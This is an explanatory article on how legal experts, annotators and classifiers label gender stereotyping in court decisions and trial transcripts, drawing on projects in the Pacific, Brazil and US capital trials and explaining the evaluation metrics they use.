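# Who labels legal texts for gender bias, and how annotation guidelines shape what a classifier learns

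## How gender bias in legal texts becomes training data

Gender bias detection in legal texts uses computer programs to find passages in court decisions and trial transcripts that judge people by stereotypes about their gender. The program is usually a classifier, which learns from passages that people have annotated, or labelled, as biased or not biased. It then assigns one of those labels to passages that nobody has labelled. Most researchers build these classifiers to study how courts behave across thousands of cases.

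The classifiers discussed here look for gender bias that judges and lawyers have written into legal texts. Bias in the AI systems that lawyers and courts use to summarise cases or predict outcomes is a separate subject. Such bias may arise, for instance, when a system learns from biased judgments. The classifiers discussed here can also be biased, because they learn what counts as bias only from their labels.

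### Why anyone searches court decisions for gender bias

A stereotype can help decide a case. Cusack (2014), in *Eliminating judicial stereotyping*, a paper for the UN human rights office, describes a Bolivian case in which an appeal court overturned a man's conviction for breaking into a woman's apartment and raping her. A witness had testified that the woman "would not be easily overpowered". According to a brief from the campaign group Equality Now, the appeal court reported that he had said the man could not possibly have overpowered her. The group argued that this change supported the myth that a strong woman who fails to fight a man off must have wanted sex.

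Legal researchers in this field work from Cook and Cusack's *Gender Stereotyping* (2010), which defines a gender stereotype as a generalised view or preconception about the attributes that men or women have, or the roles that they play or should play. Stereotyping is ascribing such an attribute or role to a person "by reason only of her or his membership in a particular group".

This definition is hard to apply to a page of text because it covers beliefs about what women should be as well as what they are, so checking facts won't always settle the matter. It also depends on why the judge ascribed something to a person, which judges seldom write down. Cusack breaks the reasoning into three steps. The stereotype is that women should be chaste, the assumption about the group is that women should abstain from sex outside marriage, and the inference about the individual is that this woman, who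 did not abstain, is a less credible witness. A judgment may contain only the last step, and the reader has to infer the others.

Courts have a legal duty to avoid reasoning based on gender stereotypes under the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which took effect in 1981 and has 189 state parties, according to *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026). Article 5(a) obliges states to work towards eliminating practices based on stereotyped roles or the idea that either sex is inferior. Article 2(f) requires them to change or abolish discriminatory laws, customs and practices. Article 2(c) requires them to protect women from discrimination through their national tribunals, and article 15(1) to give women equality with men before the law. Because these duties bind every branch of government, Cusack concludes that judges must refrain from stereotyping, ensure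 that it does not infringe anyone's rights, and ensure that women can in practice exercise their right to be free of it.

The CEDAW Committee, the group of experts that oversees the treaty, has applied these duties to particular courts. In *V.K. v. Bulgaria*, it found that two courts had refused a woman a permanent protection order against her violent partner because of preconceived notions of what counts as domestic violence. In *Vertido v. The Philippines*, it warned judges against inflexible standards for how a woman should behave when she is raped. It later wrote in General Recommendation No. 35 that all legal procedures in cases of gender-based violence must be "unaffected by gender stereotypes". In October 2026, it adopted General Recommendation No. 41, which is specifically about gender stereotypes.

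The CEDAW Committee came closest to asking for this kind of research in *General recommendation No. 33 on women's access to justice* (2015), which urged states to study their justice systems with academic institutions and civil society and to highlight practices and case law that limit women's access to justice. The committee had qualitative studies in mind, so a classifier could at most aid them, perhaps by helping researchers choose which judgments to read closely. Advocacy groups do send such findings to the committee. ICAAD, for example, submitted an analysis of stereotyping in justice systems while the committee was preparing its recommendation on stereotypes.

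The argument for using software is mostly about scale. In *Gender Bias Detection in Court Decisions*, Benatti, Severi and colleagues (2024) write that studies done by hand usually cover tens of documents, or a few hundred at most, though they also cite an analysis of more than 1,500 domestic violence cases. The São Paulo state court, which they studied, had more than 28 million cases as of 2022. In Portugal, Pinto, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar detector for judgments on gender violence in *Biased Language Detection in Court Decisions*, after a preliminary analysis suggested that some judgments fell short of the constitutional principle of equality between men and women.

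### From judgments to labelled examples

To build a classifier, researchers first choose a court and a type of case. They tend to choose cases of domestic violence, custody, rape and reproductive health, where stereotypes seem to enter judges' reasoning regularly. Benatti and colleagues collected 1,604 appeal decisions on domestic violence and 49 on parental alienation, the claim that someone, often a parent, has turned a child against the other parent. They chose the São Paulo court because it handles many cases, its website allowed automatic collection, and they knew the court. These reasons are sensible, but a classifier trained on domestic violence appeals learns only from the stereotypes that appear in them, in the language of one court.

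Next, someone writes the annotation guideline, which tells annotators what to mark and how to settle doubtful cases. The main choice is how to define bias. Benatti and colleagues drew on Cook and Cusack and treated a judge's statement as biased if it rested on the judge's own perception of how gendered features of the people involved mattered to the case, and not on evidence, results or statute. Outside law, the task can be much simpler. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, asked annotators to find sentences such as "A programmer must always carry his laptop to work", where the pronoun assigns a sex to a person who could be of either. About ten example sentences were enough guidance for that task. An annotator can label the programmer sentence almost by grammar alone, but labeling a judge's remark that a mother seemed cold in the witness box requires deciding how the judge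 uses the remark in the argument.

Some doubtful cases arise only in judgments. A judge may quote a lawyer's stereotype in order to reject it, so annotators need a rule on whether to mark the quotation. A judge may also let a lower court's stereotype pass without comment. Cusack counts that silence as judicial stereotyping too, but annotators have no sentence to mark. If the guideline covers only biased passages, they will therefore miss some of what she counts as stereotyping.

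The project then chooses who will annotate the texts, how many annotators to use, and whether they will work independently. In the Brazilian project, one person with a background in law and computer science marked the biased statements, and two specialists in law and gender gave guidance and checked the results. Doughman and Khreich used nine graduate-level annotators. A single annotator is cheaper and probably more consistent, but a single set of labels doesn't show how differently another reader would have labelled the same text.

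With two or more independent annotators, a project can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often they give the same label. The raw percentage misleads when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 passages as biased, entirely at random. They will both choose "not biased" for about 64 passages (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose "biased" for about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% without having read a word. Corrected measures subtract this chance agreement:

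corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who mark the same share of passages but agree on 84% of all passages would score (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), which is 0.5. A score of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same principle to any number of annotators. Doughman and Khreich obtained an alpha of 0.75 and took it as a sign that the sentences were clear and that the annotators understood the criteria the same way. They also included a few sentences with known answers to test whether the annotators understood the task. This test is useful because annotators who learned from the same guideline can agree by repeating its mistakes.

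An annotator can label a whole judgment, a single sentence or something in between. The Brazilian annotator recorded the biased statements themselves, along with their target, such as the victim or the defendant. In a scheme with only two labels, any text that annotators read and leave unmarked counts as unbiased. If they overlook a biased passage (a missed positive), the classifier will learn from it as an example of unbiased text. The finished labels, including any such mistakes, become the gold standard, the set of answers the project treats as correct.

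Judgments are usually too long for the classifier to process whole. Many language models of the type used in this work accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so developers cut each judgment into chunks and choose how long the chunks are and which parts of the text to keep. Benatti and colleagues measured chunks in sentences. For training, they kept the parts that looked relevant to the task, having noticed that biased statements tended to appear in the argument in the middle of a decision, with the verdict near the beginning or end.

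Splitting a text into chunks removes context, and sometimes the bias is visible only in context. The Bolivian appeal court's line about the woman's strength reads like an ordinary summary of testimony. Only someone who had the witness's own words could see that the court had changed them. A classifier that reads only the judgment, whether whole or in chunks, doesn't have those words.

Developers choose a starting model and decide how to divide the labelled data. The Brazilian team started with a model already trained on general Portuguese and split its examples into portions of 72%, 18% and 10%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the labels in the largest portion. Developers use the 18% to compare versions of the model and hold back the 10% for a final test. All the chunks of one judgment should go in the same portion, because otherwise the model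 may score well only because it was trained on other parts of the same case.

### Scoring the classifier

The last choice is how to score the result. Suppose 20 of 100 passages are biased according to the gold standard. The classifier flags 25 passages, 15 of which are among those 20.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not biased | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

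Precision is the share of flagged passages that are biased (15 of 25, or 60%). Recall is the share of biased passages that the classifier flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Accuracy is the share of all passages that it labels correctly (15 biased and 70 unbiased out of 100, or 85%). Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on biased passages (75%) and on unbiased passages (70 of 80, or 87.5%), which is 81.25%.

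Balanced accuracy is needed because plain accuracy can make a useless classifier look good. A program that flags nothing gets the 80 unbiased passages right and scores 80% accuracy, only five points below the working classifier. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% on the biased passages and 100% on the unbiased ones. Biased texts were also a minority in the Brazilian data (about 18% of the annotated domestic violence decisions), and Benatti and colleagues reported balanced accuracy.

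But balanced accuracy implies a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. In the example, each biased passage the classifier misses lowers the score by 2.5 points, and each unbiased passage it wrongly flags lowers it by 0.625, so a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. That ratio comes from the 80:20 mix of passages, not from anyone's view of which error does more harm.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how precision falls when bias is rarer than in the training data. Suppose the same classifier reads 1,000 passages, of which 20 are biased. It still finds 15 of them, but it now wrongly flags about 122 of the other 980, so precision drops from 60% to about 11% while balanced accuracy stays at 81.25%. Precision is likely to fall similarly when researchers train a classifier on case types chosen for their stereotypes and then run it on a court's whole output.

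The error rate also depends on whether passages or whole decisions are scored. When the Brazilian team applied its classifier to full decisions, it treated a decision as biased if any of its passages was flagged. The classifier in the example wrongly flags one unbiased passage in eight. If its errors were independent, it would flag about 74% of entirely unbiased decisions that were ten passages long. Errors within one decision are probably not independent, so the true figure would differ, but an error rate that is tolerable for passages can lead to a much worse one for decisions.

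All of these scores measure agreement with the gold standard, whether or not its labels are correct. If the annotators missed a biased passage and the classifier found it, that would count as an error. The scores therefore depend heavily on who labels the texts and how, and researchers hold four main views on this. The first is that legal experts should apply a stated standard, as projects in Brazil and the Pacific have done. The second is that lawyers should discuss the passages and agree on the labels, as they did in a study of US capital trials. The third is that many annotators should label each text and the dataset should preserve their disagreements. The fourth is that automatic measures and language models can do much of the work.

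## The case for legal experts who apply a stated standard

The case for expert annotators starts from the legal duties described above. If a judge who reasons from a gender stereotype commits a legal wrong, an annotator has to decide whether the judge was entitled to reason that way. Readers who don't know what a court may consider at that stage of a case can only guess. Domestic law sometimes settles the matter. In a training toolkit for judges, the Federal Court of Australia (2021) cites research showing that Pacific judges kept reducing sentences because of gender stereotypes and customary reconciliation, even though legislation in some countries explicitly prohibited it. Readers who don't know the statute may see only leniency in such a passage, but a lawyer who knows it can label the passage with some confidence.

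Many readers also share the stereotypes. Judges in the Pacific often shorten a man's sentence because his family depends on his income, and plenty of people would call that sensible, even when he attacked a member of that family. If a project recruits annotators from the general public and uses the majority label, its classifier will probably learn to miss the most widely accepted stereotypes.

Supporters of this approach ask legal experts to write down what they count as bias, so that a critic can point to a rule and say why it is wrong. Labels are much harder to criticize this way when they come from a crowd of annotators who don't explain their impressions. The argument doesn't require the experts to be neutral.

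### What lawyers record in Pacific sentencing decisions

The largest project of this kind is TrackGBV (GBV stands for gender-based violence), which the International Center for Advocates Against Discrimination (ICAAD) began in 2013. For its pilot study, *An Analysis of Judicial Sentencing Practices in Sexual & Gender-Based Violence Cases* (2016), ICAAD worked with the law firm DLA Piper on 908 sentencing records from seven countries, found through a randomised search of PacLII, a public database of Pacific case law. By the time of sentencing, the offender has already pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, so the researchers could set aside disputes about the facts and look only at the reasons for a lighter sentence.

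The pilot study looked for "contentious factors", which it defined as those that, when a court uses them in mitigation, "discriminate against the victim/survivor on the basis of her gender". This definition contains a legal conclusion, so a coder who records that a judge relied on such a factor is in effect finding discrimination. Contentious factors came up in 75% of cases and reduced the sentence in 52%. In about 21% of cases, the defence raised one and the judge rejected it.

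ICAAD then turned the method into a handbook, *Sexual and Gender-Based Violence in the Pacific Islands* (2018), which its two co-founders and four lawyers from Clifford Chance drafted over 18 months. Most of it is background that a coder needs before judging a case, on rape myths, customary practices, international human rights law and the law of the Pacific countries. The coding instructions cover how to find and classify cases, identify contentious factors and interpret the results, with four sample cases.

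Most of the coders are lawyers who work pro bono through firms including Clifford Chance, Linklaters and Manatt, Phelps & Phillips. At an event covered by the ABA Journal, a Clifford Chance lawyer said the firm's London office alone had reviewed around 2,000 cases. Staff of the Fiji Women's Rights Movement also code cases, and the movement's director says on ICAAD's *TrackGBV* project page that they have adapted the method for their own advocacy. The movement also publishes its own research, including an analysis of 482 High Court rape cases that Scoop covered in 2026 in *FWRM Ten-Year Analysis Exposes Disturbing Patterns Of Sexual Violence Against Girls*.

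The coders check each decision against 51 variables, according to ICAAD's *TrackGBV* report on the seven countries. They record whether the defence or the judge brought up a contentious factor and whether the judge used it to justify a shorter sentence. They sort the factors into three categories:

- **Gender stereotypes** include rape myths and the argument that the offender is his family's sole breadwinner.
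- **Customary practices** include apologies, compensation and reconciliation outside court.
- **Other contentious factors** are any others that unjustly favour the offender's interests over the victim's, such as credit for taking part in church activities.

Other variables cover how the court handled the case, such as whether the judge cited a medical report or treated a man with a clear history of violence as a first-time offender.

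*State v Tagi* (2019), a Fijian case in ICAAD's *TrackGBV* country report, shows why the coding needs a trained reader. A magistrate sentenced a man for assaulting his wife. He started at nine months and added six because the man had used a weapon. He then took off six because the man was 32, a farmer and married with four children, and three more for pleading guilty. The magistrate refused to give any weight to a letter from the wife confirming that the couple had reconciled. This was the only passage where he followed the standard, but a program that searched for the word "reconciliation" would have flagged it.

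In *State v Koroivalu* (2020), a landlord sexually assaulted his 15-year-old tenant. The judge took a year off the sentence for several reasons, including the man's age (49), his eight children and his community service. ICAAD recorded this as the breadwinner argument. In ICAAD's summary, the judge mentions the children but not the man's income, so the coders seem to have inferred the argument. They may well be right, but another lawyer using the same handbook could have left out that label.

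Contentious factors came up in about 77% of the 2,492 decisions that ICAAD analysed across the region, and affected the sentence in about 52%. The 77% figure includes cases where judges rejected the arguments, so it is not a rate of judicial bias. When ICAAD (2023) announced the results, it rounded this figure up and described it as the share of cases that "raised some form of bias".

ICAAD also found that in cases with charges similar to rape, sentences were on average a third shorter when contentious factors came up. Much of this gap may have other causes. In Fiji the gap was 7.1 years, but the average sentence reduction in rape cases with contentious factors was only 2.6 years in 2010–2014 and 1.9 years in 2015–2021. Perhaps the factors came up more often in less serious cases, or in years when sentences were generally shorter.

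Courts and governments have used this work. ICAAD says its research informed a change to sexual offence law in the Solomon Islands in 2016 and directives it helped to draft, which were sent to all Fijian judges and magistrates in 2018. It also drafted five directives for Samoa, and the Pacific Judicial Strengthening Initiative included its findings in training materials for judges, according to ICAAD. The Supreme Court of Tonga has cited an ICAAD report. These uses are probably the best practical argument for expert labelling. A chief justice would be unlikely to issue directives based on a crowd's impressions, whereas ICAAD could say that its coders had applied duties that already bound the courts.

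ICAAD presents its Fijian data as evidence that the training and directives worked. Contentious factors reduced sentences in 55.6% of cases in 2010–2014 and in about 31% in 2015–2021, after ICAAD began working with the judiciary. But there was no comparison group, and ICAAD was measuring the effect of its own programme. Its totals also imply a rate of about 26% for 2000–2009, which means the rate roughly doubled before the training began and can change a lot for other reasons.

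### A classifier trained on the Fijian labels

Reviewing and validating a single case takes an hour, according to ICAAD's *Gender Justice & Ending Violence* page, so ICAAD has long been interested in automation. It began with the easier task of finding the relevant cases. Guilhem, in *Applying machine learning to detect judicial bias in the Pacific Islands*, describes how the human rights technology group HURIDOCS trained a program on 8,000 cases that ICAAD had already sorted. In ICAAD's own trials, a classifier reached an F-score of 96% for sexual assault cases and 81% for domestic violence cases, though it had some trouble separating relevant cases from irrelevant ones, as ICAAD's *TrackGBV* page on supervised learning explains. The F-score, or F1, combines precision and recall:

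F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Detecting Evidence of Gender Discrimination in Fijian Court Documents* (2020), Sexton and Tozzi trained several classifiers on labels from ICAAD. ICAAD gave them 13,384 Fijian court documents, and its coders had labelled the 809 that concerned gender-based violence. About 58% of the labelled documents in the training portion contained evidence of discrimination. Gender stereotypes appeared in 38%, customary practices in 25% and other factors in 28%, with some documents in more than one category. Phrases such as "domestic violence" make the type of case fairly obvious, but few phrases do the same for bias, and the classifiers scored lower at detecting bias than at identifying the type of case.

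The coders had labelled whole documents, which averaged about 1,500 words in the training portion. A positive label therefore told the program that there was discrimination somewhere in the document, but not where. Sexton and Tozzi compared three types of program:

- **NBSVM** is the simplest. It gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in one class of document than in the other.
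- **Convolutional neural networks (CNNs)** look for short sequences of words, here two to six words long, that help to separate the classes.
- **BERT and Longformer** are language models that had already learned from large amounts of general text. BERT can read 512 tokens at a time and Longformer up to 4,096.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBSVM | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
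| CNN, word meanings learned in training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| CNN, word meanings learned from Fijian legal texts | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT, last 512 tokens only | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| BERT, results combined across chunks | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Longformer, best setting | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

These scores are modest. About 59% of the validation documents were positive, and if the test documents were similar, a program that flagged every document would get an accuracy of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74. Only Longformer and NBSVM have a higher F1. The F1 scores for BERT may not be comparable with the others, because its recall equals its accuracy in both rows, as happens when recall is a weighted average over both classes. NBSVM's precision of 0.90 also seems inconsistent with its other scores, because it would imply an accuracy of about 0.76 instead of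 0.70. With only 81 to 162 documents in the test sets, chance could easily explain differences of a few points between models.

Choosing which part of the document to give BERT made a larger difference. Its accuracy was 0.74 with the last 512 tokens and 0.64 with the first 512. Sexton and Tozzi explain that Fijian judges usually weigh mitigating factors towards the end, which a lawyer who knew these documents could have told them in advance. Longformer should have avoided the problem by processing more of each document, but because of memory limits, its best result also came from 512 tokens.

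Another test showed which words the classifiers relied on. It used a made-up example in which a judge takes two years off a man's sentence because he is the sole breadwinner. Words were removed one at a time to see how the predictions changed. NBSVM relied on sensible words, those about the man's position in his family and the reduction of his sentence. The CNN that had learned word meanings from Fijian legal texts classified the example as unbiased.

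Sexton and Tozzi concluded that 809 documents were too few, and that experts should label the sentences that contain discrimination as well as the documents. They also considered false positives worse than misses in this setting. ICAAD is now using its labels for ImpartialAI, a tool based on language models.

### Brazilian appeal decisions, marked statement by statement

In Brazil, Benatti and colleagues did mark the individual statements in decisions from 2012 to 2019. They annotated all 49 decisions on parental alienation, since there were so few, and a random 160 (10%) of the 1,604 on domestic violence. Annotating all 1,604 would have taken a great deal of expert time and, as they point out, defeated the purpose of automating the work.

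Raysa Benatti labeled the biased statements. Fabiana Severi and another specialist in law and gender guided her and checked the labels. The team also recorded 16 attributes of each domestic violence decision, including the crime and the sentence before and after the appeal, but the classifier learned only from the bias labels.

The guideline for domestic violence cases gives examples of four groups of biased statements. One group concerns the couple's relationship, such as a remark that the violence was mutual or that the woman went back to the man. Another concerns the woman herself, such as a suggestion that her behaviour caused the attack. The other two are descriptions of the accused man's character and general claims about family values or women's natural fragility. The parental alienation guideline has similar groups, with examples such as calling a mother "prone to emotional outbursts"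 or assuming how an abused child would behave. Some of these examples are open to dispute, but readers can at least see them.

The team also relied on expert judgement to choose the training text. It removed headers, electronic signatures and other clutter, then kept only the chunks that looked relevant to someone who knew the field. This excluded irrelevant text, but also some kinds of passage that appear in the full decisions the program would later process.

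The team had few biased examples, so they made more by replacing words with synonyms. In English, "a troubled relationship" might become "a stormy relationship". The program went through each training text, skipping very common words such as articles and prepositions, and decided at random whether to replace each remaining word. The researchers tried replacement rates of 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. In biased texts, the program first looked for a synonym in a dictionary the team had built from the words most associated with bias in the annotated chunks. If the word wasn't there, it used a general Portuguese dictionary, which was the only one it used for unbiased texts.

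The special dictionary kept the replacements closer to the language of the subject. But synonyms found only in that dictionary would appear mostly in biased examples, so the program could have learned to detect those synonyms instead of the bias. This wouldn't have raised the validation scores, because the team replaced words only in the training texts, but the program could still have flagged harmless sentences that contained those synonyms.

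The classifier itself was BERTimbau, a version of BERT trained on Brazilian Portuguese. The team adapted it in two ways:

1. **Baseline fine-tuning** kept the whole network fixed except for its last layer, which makes the final choice between biased and unbiased. The program could change how it used BERTimbau's existing picture of a text, but not the picture itself.
2. **Deep fine-tuning** adjusted the last five layers. Preliminary experiments had given the best results with four to six. With seven or more, the program increasingly overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

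The 16 experiments covered every combination of two datasets, two methods and four replacement rates. On the domestic violence cases, the best balanced accuracy was 74.5% with baseline fine-tuning and 88.9% with deep fine-tuning. On the parental alienation cases, it was 87.9% with baseline fine-tuning and 95.8% with deep fine-tuning. These are validation scores, since the test portions were too small to give statistically significant results. How to interpret them also depends on how complete the labels were.

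With baseline fine-tuning, replacing every eligible word with a synonym raised balanced accuracy on the domestic violence cases from 69.2% to 74.5%. With deep fine-tuning, replacing 30% of eligible words raised it from 85.7% to 88.9%, but replacing all of them left it at 85.7%.

Benatti and colleagues say they needed experts to select, collect, annotate, clean, chunk and document the data. They also want experts to assess the output, and warn that using the tool without that review could lead someone to wrongly accuse a particular judge or court chamber. They caution against "participation washing", in which a project invites experts to take part without giving them a meaningful role.

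The researchers describe many of their decisions as value-charged, from choosing the data to choosing the evaluation metric. Their views on gender, which can affect each of these decisions, follow Judith Butler's theory that people produce gender partly through language. They accept that their definitions are limited by what they have read and how they understood it, and that sorting statements into biased and unbiased loses some nuance. They still think the definitions are acceptable as science, because the definitions are reasoned and others can examine them.

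### Whether experts only reproduce their own theory

The obvious worry is that a small group who share a theory will find what it leads them to expect. Severi and the other checker work in the same field, and the annotation decisions rested mainly on Cook and Cusack's work. If that work defines bias too broadly or too narrowly, a checker who accepts it probably won't notice. The classifier will then repeat the mistake across thousands of decisions, and the results may look like independent evidence for the theory.

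This worry applies to some examples in the Brazilian guideline, which tells annotators to mark text that describes the defendant as "twisted" or "prone to crime". Benatti and colleagues concede that such stereotypes are not in themselves about gender, but include them because they see courts tending to take violence seriously when the man seems dangerous and to dismiss it otherwise. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they built it into the labels, so the classifier's results can't be used to test it. In the Pacific, similarly, a lawyer might say that courts give credit for community service to all sorts of offenders, including burglars, and ask why it counts as gender discrimination here.

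Benatti and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that annotation carries the researchers' own biases. They say they tried to reduce these by describing the process thoroughly and basing each decision on knowledge of the field. Relying on that knowledge doesn't answer a critic who doubts the field's theory, but describing the process partly does, because the critic can point to the example about "twisted" defendants in the public guideline and argue for removing it. ICAAD's three categories make this even easier, because anyone with the data can drop the "other factors" and recount. Annotators without a guideline also have their own theories, which nobody can inspect.

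Disclosure works less well for individual labels. A published rule doesn't show whether another expert would apply it the same way, as the inferred breadwinner argument in *Koroivalu* illustrates. Benatti and colleagues report no agreement statistic, and they couldn't have calculated one, because one person marked the statements and the other two only checked her marks. ICAAD was better placed to measure agreement because it reviewed 1,860 of its 2,492 decisions a second time, but its report gives no figure for how often the second reviewers changed a label.

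Outsiders can check some of this work. Many of the Pacific decisions are free to read online, so a sceptical lawyer can compare ICAAD's published examples with the judgments. The Brazilian labels are harder to get. The dataset's page, *Revealing Gender Biases in (TJSP) Court Decisions with Natural Language Processing* (2023), lists access as restricted, and researchers must first sign an undertaking. The restriction is reasonable because the decisions contain details of people's health, sex lives and children. A lawyer who signed could label the same 160 decisions from the published guideline without seeing Benatti's marks. At ICAAD's pace of an hour per case, that would take about a month.

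## The case for labels settled by discussion among lawyers

An expert who follows a written standard can still overlook a passage, or label the same passage differently on another day. Some researchers therefore want lawyers to discuss doubtful passages before anyone treats a label as correct. Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues (2024), in *Automate or Assist?*, make this case from a study of gender stereotypes in US death penalty trials. Like the Brazilian and Fijian teams, they trained a classifier on labels from people with legal training. They then used differences between the classifier's labels and those people's labels to choose passages for a panel of lawyers to discuss.

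They conclude that expert labels of this kind are too inconsistent to serve as a gold standard, so a classifier that imitates them can't replace the experts. They think the classifier is most useful when it makes experts reconsider a label or a rule.

Lawyers may want to use findings of bias in an appeal, where the other side will attack any label that looks like one person's impression. Several lawyers who have argued over a passage and written down their reasons can probably defend its label better than a lone annotator could.

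### Marking eight capital trials

The team obtained the trial transcripts of all 47 cisgender women who were on death row in the United States in January 2024. They studied the eight that software could convert to text most cleanly. These run from 1,126 to 3,415 pages and average 351,000 words. A capital trial has a guilt phase, in which the jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime, and a penalty phase, in which the jury (or occasionally a judge) chooses the sentence. The study covered both phases, including witness testimony and each side's arguments.

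Two lawyers with close experience of capital trials read some of the material and drafted a list of themes. Graduate assistants with legal backgrounds trained on these themes and then marked the eight transcripts in full.

| Theme | What the assistants marked | Sentences marked | Average share of a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Descriptions of the defendant's emotions, or of her lack of them | 255 | 0.14% |
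| Hypersexualisation | Descriptions of her as promiscuous or adulterous, and attacks on her sexual expression | 339 | 0.17% |
| Betrayal of gender norms | Descriptions of her as manipulative, greedy, evil or deceitful | 793 | 0.34% |
| Bad mother | Descriptions of her as a bad mother | 148 | 0.06% |

The annotation took more than 300 hours, not counting training and weekly meetings to settle questions. At that pace, annotating all 47 transcripts would take over 1,700 hours. To keep the work manageable, only one assistant read each transcript, so the team couldn't calculate inter-annotator agreement.

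The team could still see that the marks were uneven. Some assistants marked single sentences, while others marked whole conversations, including answers such as "yes" and "no" that mean nothing alone. They also missed passages that fitted the themes. The number of sentences marked for betrayal of gender norms ranged from 2 in one trial to 258 in another. Because each transcript had only one reader, nobody can tell whether the prosecutors argued those cases very differently or the assistants read the theme differently.

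### Training a classifier on the assistants' marks

For the second phase, Wen-Yi and colleagues set these doubts aside and treated the marks as a gold standard. They trained a separate classifier for each theme, because one sentence can belong to several, using LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts.

The classifier needed some context. A prosecutor's question about the defendant's demeanour belongs under emotions if the witness answers that she looked calm, but not if the witness can't recall. The team therefore cut each transcript into windows of ten sentences, each starting one sentence later than the previous window. The classifier estimated whether a window contained at least one marked sentence. Each sentence then received the average score of the ten windows that included it.

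Consecutive sentences with scores above 0.5 formed a passage. Many passages described a witness or a victim, so the team also used software to identify words that refer to the same person. The team kept a passage only if at least one sentence scored above 0.9 and seemed to be about the defendant. To test the classifier on unfamiliar cases, the team trained it on seven trials and ran it on the eighth, and repeated this so that each of the eight trials was left out of training once.

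The classifier performed poorly when judged against the assistants' marks. Average precision for passages was 27% for betrayal of gender norms, 15% for emotions, 13% for hypersexualisation and 6% for bad mother. Recall for sentences ranged from 25% for bad mother to 48% for emotions. LEGAL-BERT is a small model, and current language models can read far more of a transcript at once, so newer systems might do better. But the scores also count it as an error when the classifier correctly flags a passage that an assistant overlooked.

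### What the lawyers decided

The third phase tested some of those apparent mistakes. For each theme, the study's first author took the three passages from each trial that the classifier scored highest among those the assistant had left unmarked. They also added the six to eight lowest-scoring passages that an assistant had marked. Three lawyers who had represented defendants in capital trials then discussed each passage and decided together whether at least one sentence fitted the theme. If the lawyers couldn't agree, they recorded the passage as undecided.

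The lawyers knew that the classifier and the assistant disagreed about every passage, but not which of them had flagged it. This is a stricter check than the one in the Brazilian project, where the specialists reviewed a colleague's marks. The lawyers needed only about three hours for all 116 passages.

| Theme | Only the classifier flagged: accepted / rejected / undecided | Only the assistant marked: accepted / rejected / undecided | Undecided overall |
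|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 16 / 5 / 1 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 4% |
| Betrayal of gender norms | 13 / 7 / 4 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 16% |
| Bad mother | 2 / 12 / 4 | 6 / 1 / 1 | 19% |
| Hypersexualisation | 0 / 21 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 0 | 10% |
| All themes | 31 / 45 / 12 | 21 / 5 / 2 | 12% |

The lawyers chose the assistants' label on 66 passages and the classifier's on 36. The classifier was less reliable than the assistants on these passages, but it led the lawyers to overturn 36 labels that most projects would have treated as correct.

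Some of the passages the assistants missed fit the themes so clearly that recognizing them takes no legal training. One assistant did not mark a speech that called the defendant a "heartless schemer" and "queen of greed and evil". Another missed a prosecutor's remark that the defendant had shown no remorse during the trial. They may have missed these passages because readers get tired and relevant sentences are rare (about one in 1,600 for the "bad mother" theme).

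The classifier did best on emotions, probably because words such as "calm", "agitated" and "upset" make the theme easy to identify. It had more trouble when a speaker only implied the emotion. For example, it missed a passage in which a witness described being taken aback that a woman under arrest for her daughter's murder was worrying about food.

The lawyers accepted none of the 24 hypersexualisation passages that only the classifier had flagged. They found 13 unrelated to the theme, including one about how the defendant had met her second husband while working at a supermarket. In another, a witness admitted to years of sex with his brother's wife, and the lawyers couldn't tell whether the wife was the defendant. They spent 65 minutes on this theme, and one and a half to two times as long per sentence as on the other themes.

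The lawyers decided whether a passage fitted a theme, which is easier than deciding whether it was biased. They accepted a passage that described a defendant as agitated because it portrayed her emotions. Prosecutors presumably describe men as agitated too, so the emotions label doesn't by itself show that anyone relied on a gender stereotype.

### Separating facts from value judgements

The review led the lawyers to change the annotation guideline in two places. They found that the assistants had often missed descriptions of a lack of remorse, so they added a "remorseless" subcategory under emotions. Under "bad mother", they created a separate code for factual accounts of crimes against the defendant's child.

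The second change came from passages like one in which a speaker told the court that the defendant had spent months trying to get a man to kill her daughter. The speaker said the man eventually told the girl's father that the defendant wouldn't leave him alone about it.

Read literally, the theme covers this passage. Almost anyone, and surely a juror, would think a woman who tries to have her daughter killed is a bad mother. But the prosecution can hardly present such a case without describing what she did. The passage doesn't comment on how mothers should behave, and the speaker could have made the same accusation in nearly the same words if the intended victim had been a business partner. Some of the lawyers considered the passage a factual statement, and the group left it undecided.

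The three lawyers had no such trouble with a passage in which a speaker said the defendant felt that her daughter was ruining her life, then added that the case was about the defendant and not her daughter. All three found a value judgement here, that a mother should care more about her daughter than about herself. This seems right, but the passage could also be evidence of a motive, so even the clearer example mixes fact with judgement.

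Sometimes the lawyers' decision depended on a few words. They considered "she now goes and has another baby" judgemental, but not "She has another baby". An annotator who reads quickly could easily miss the difference.

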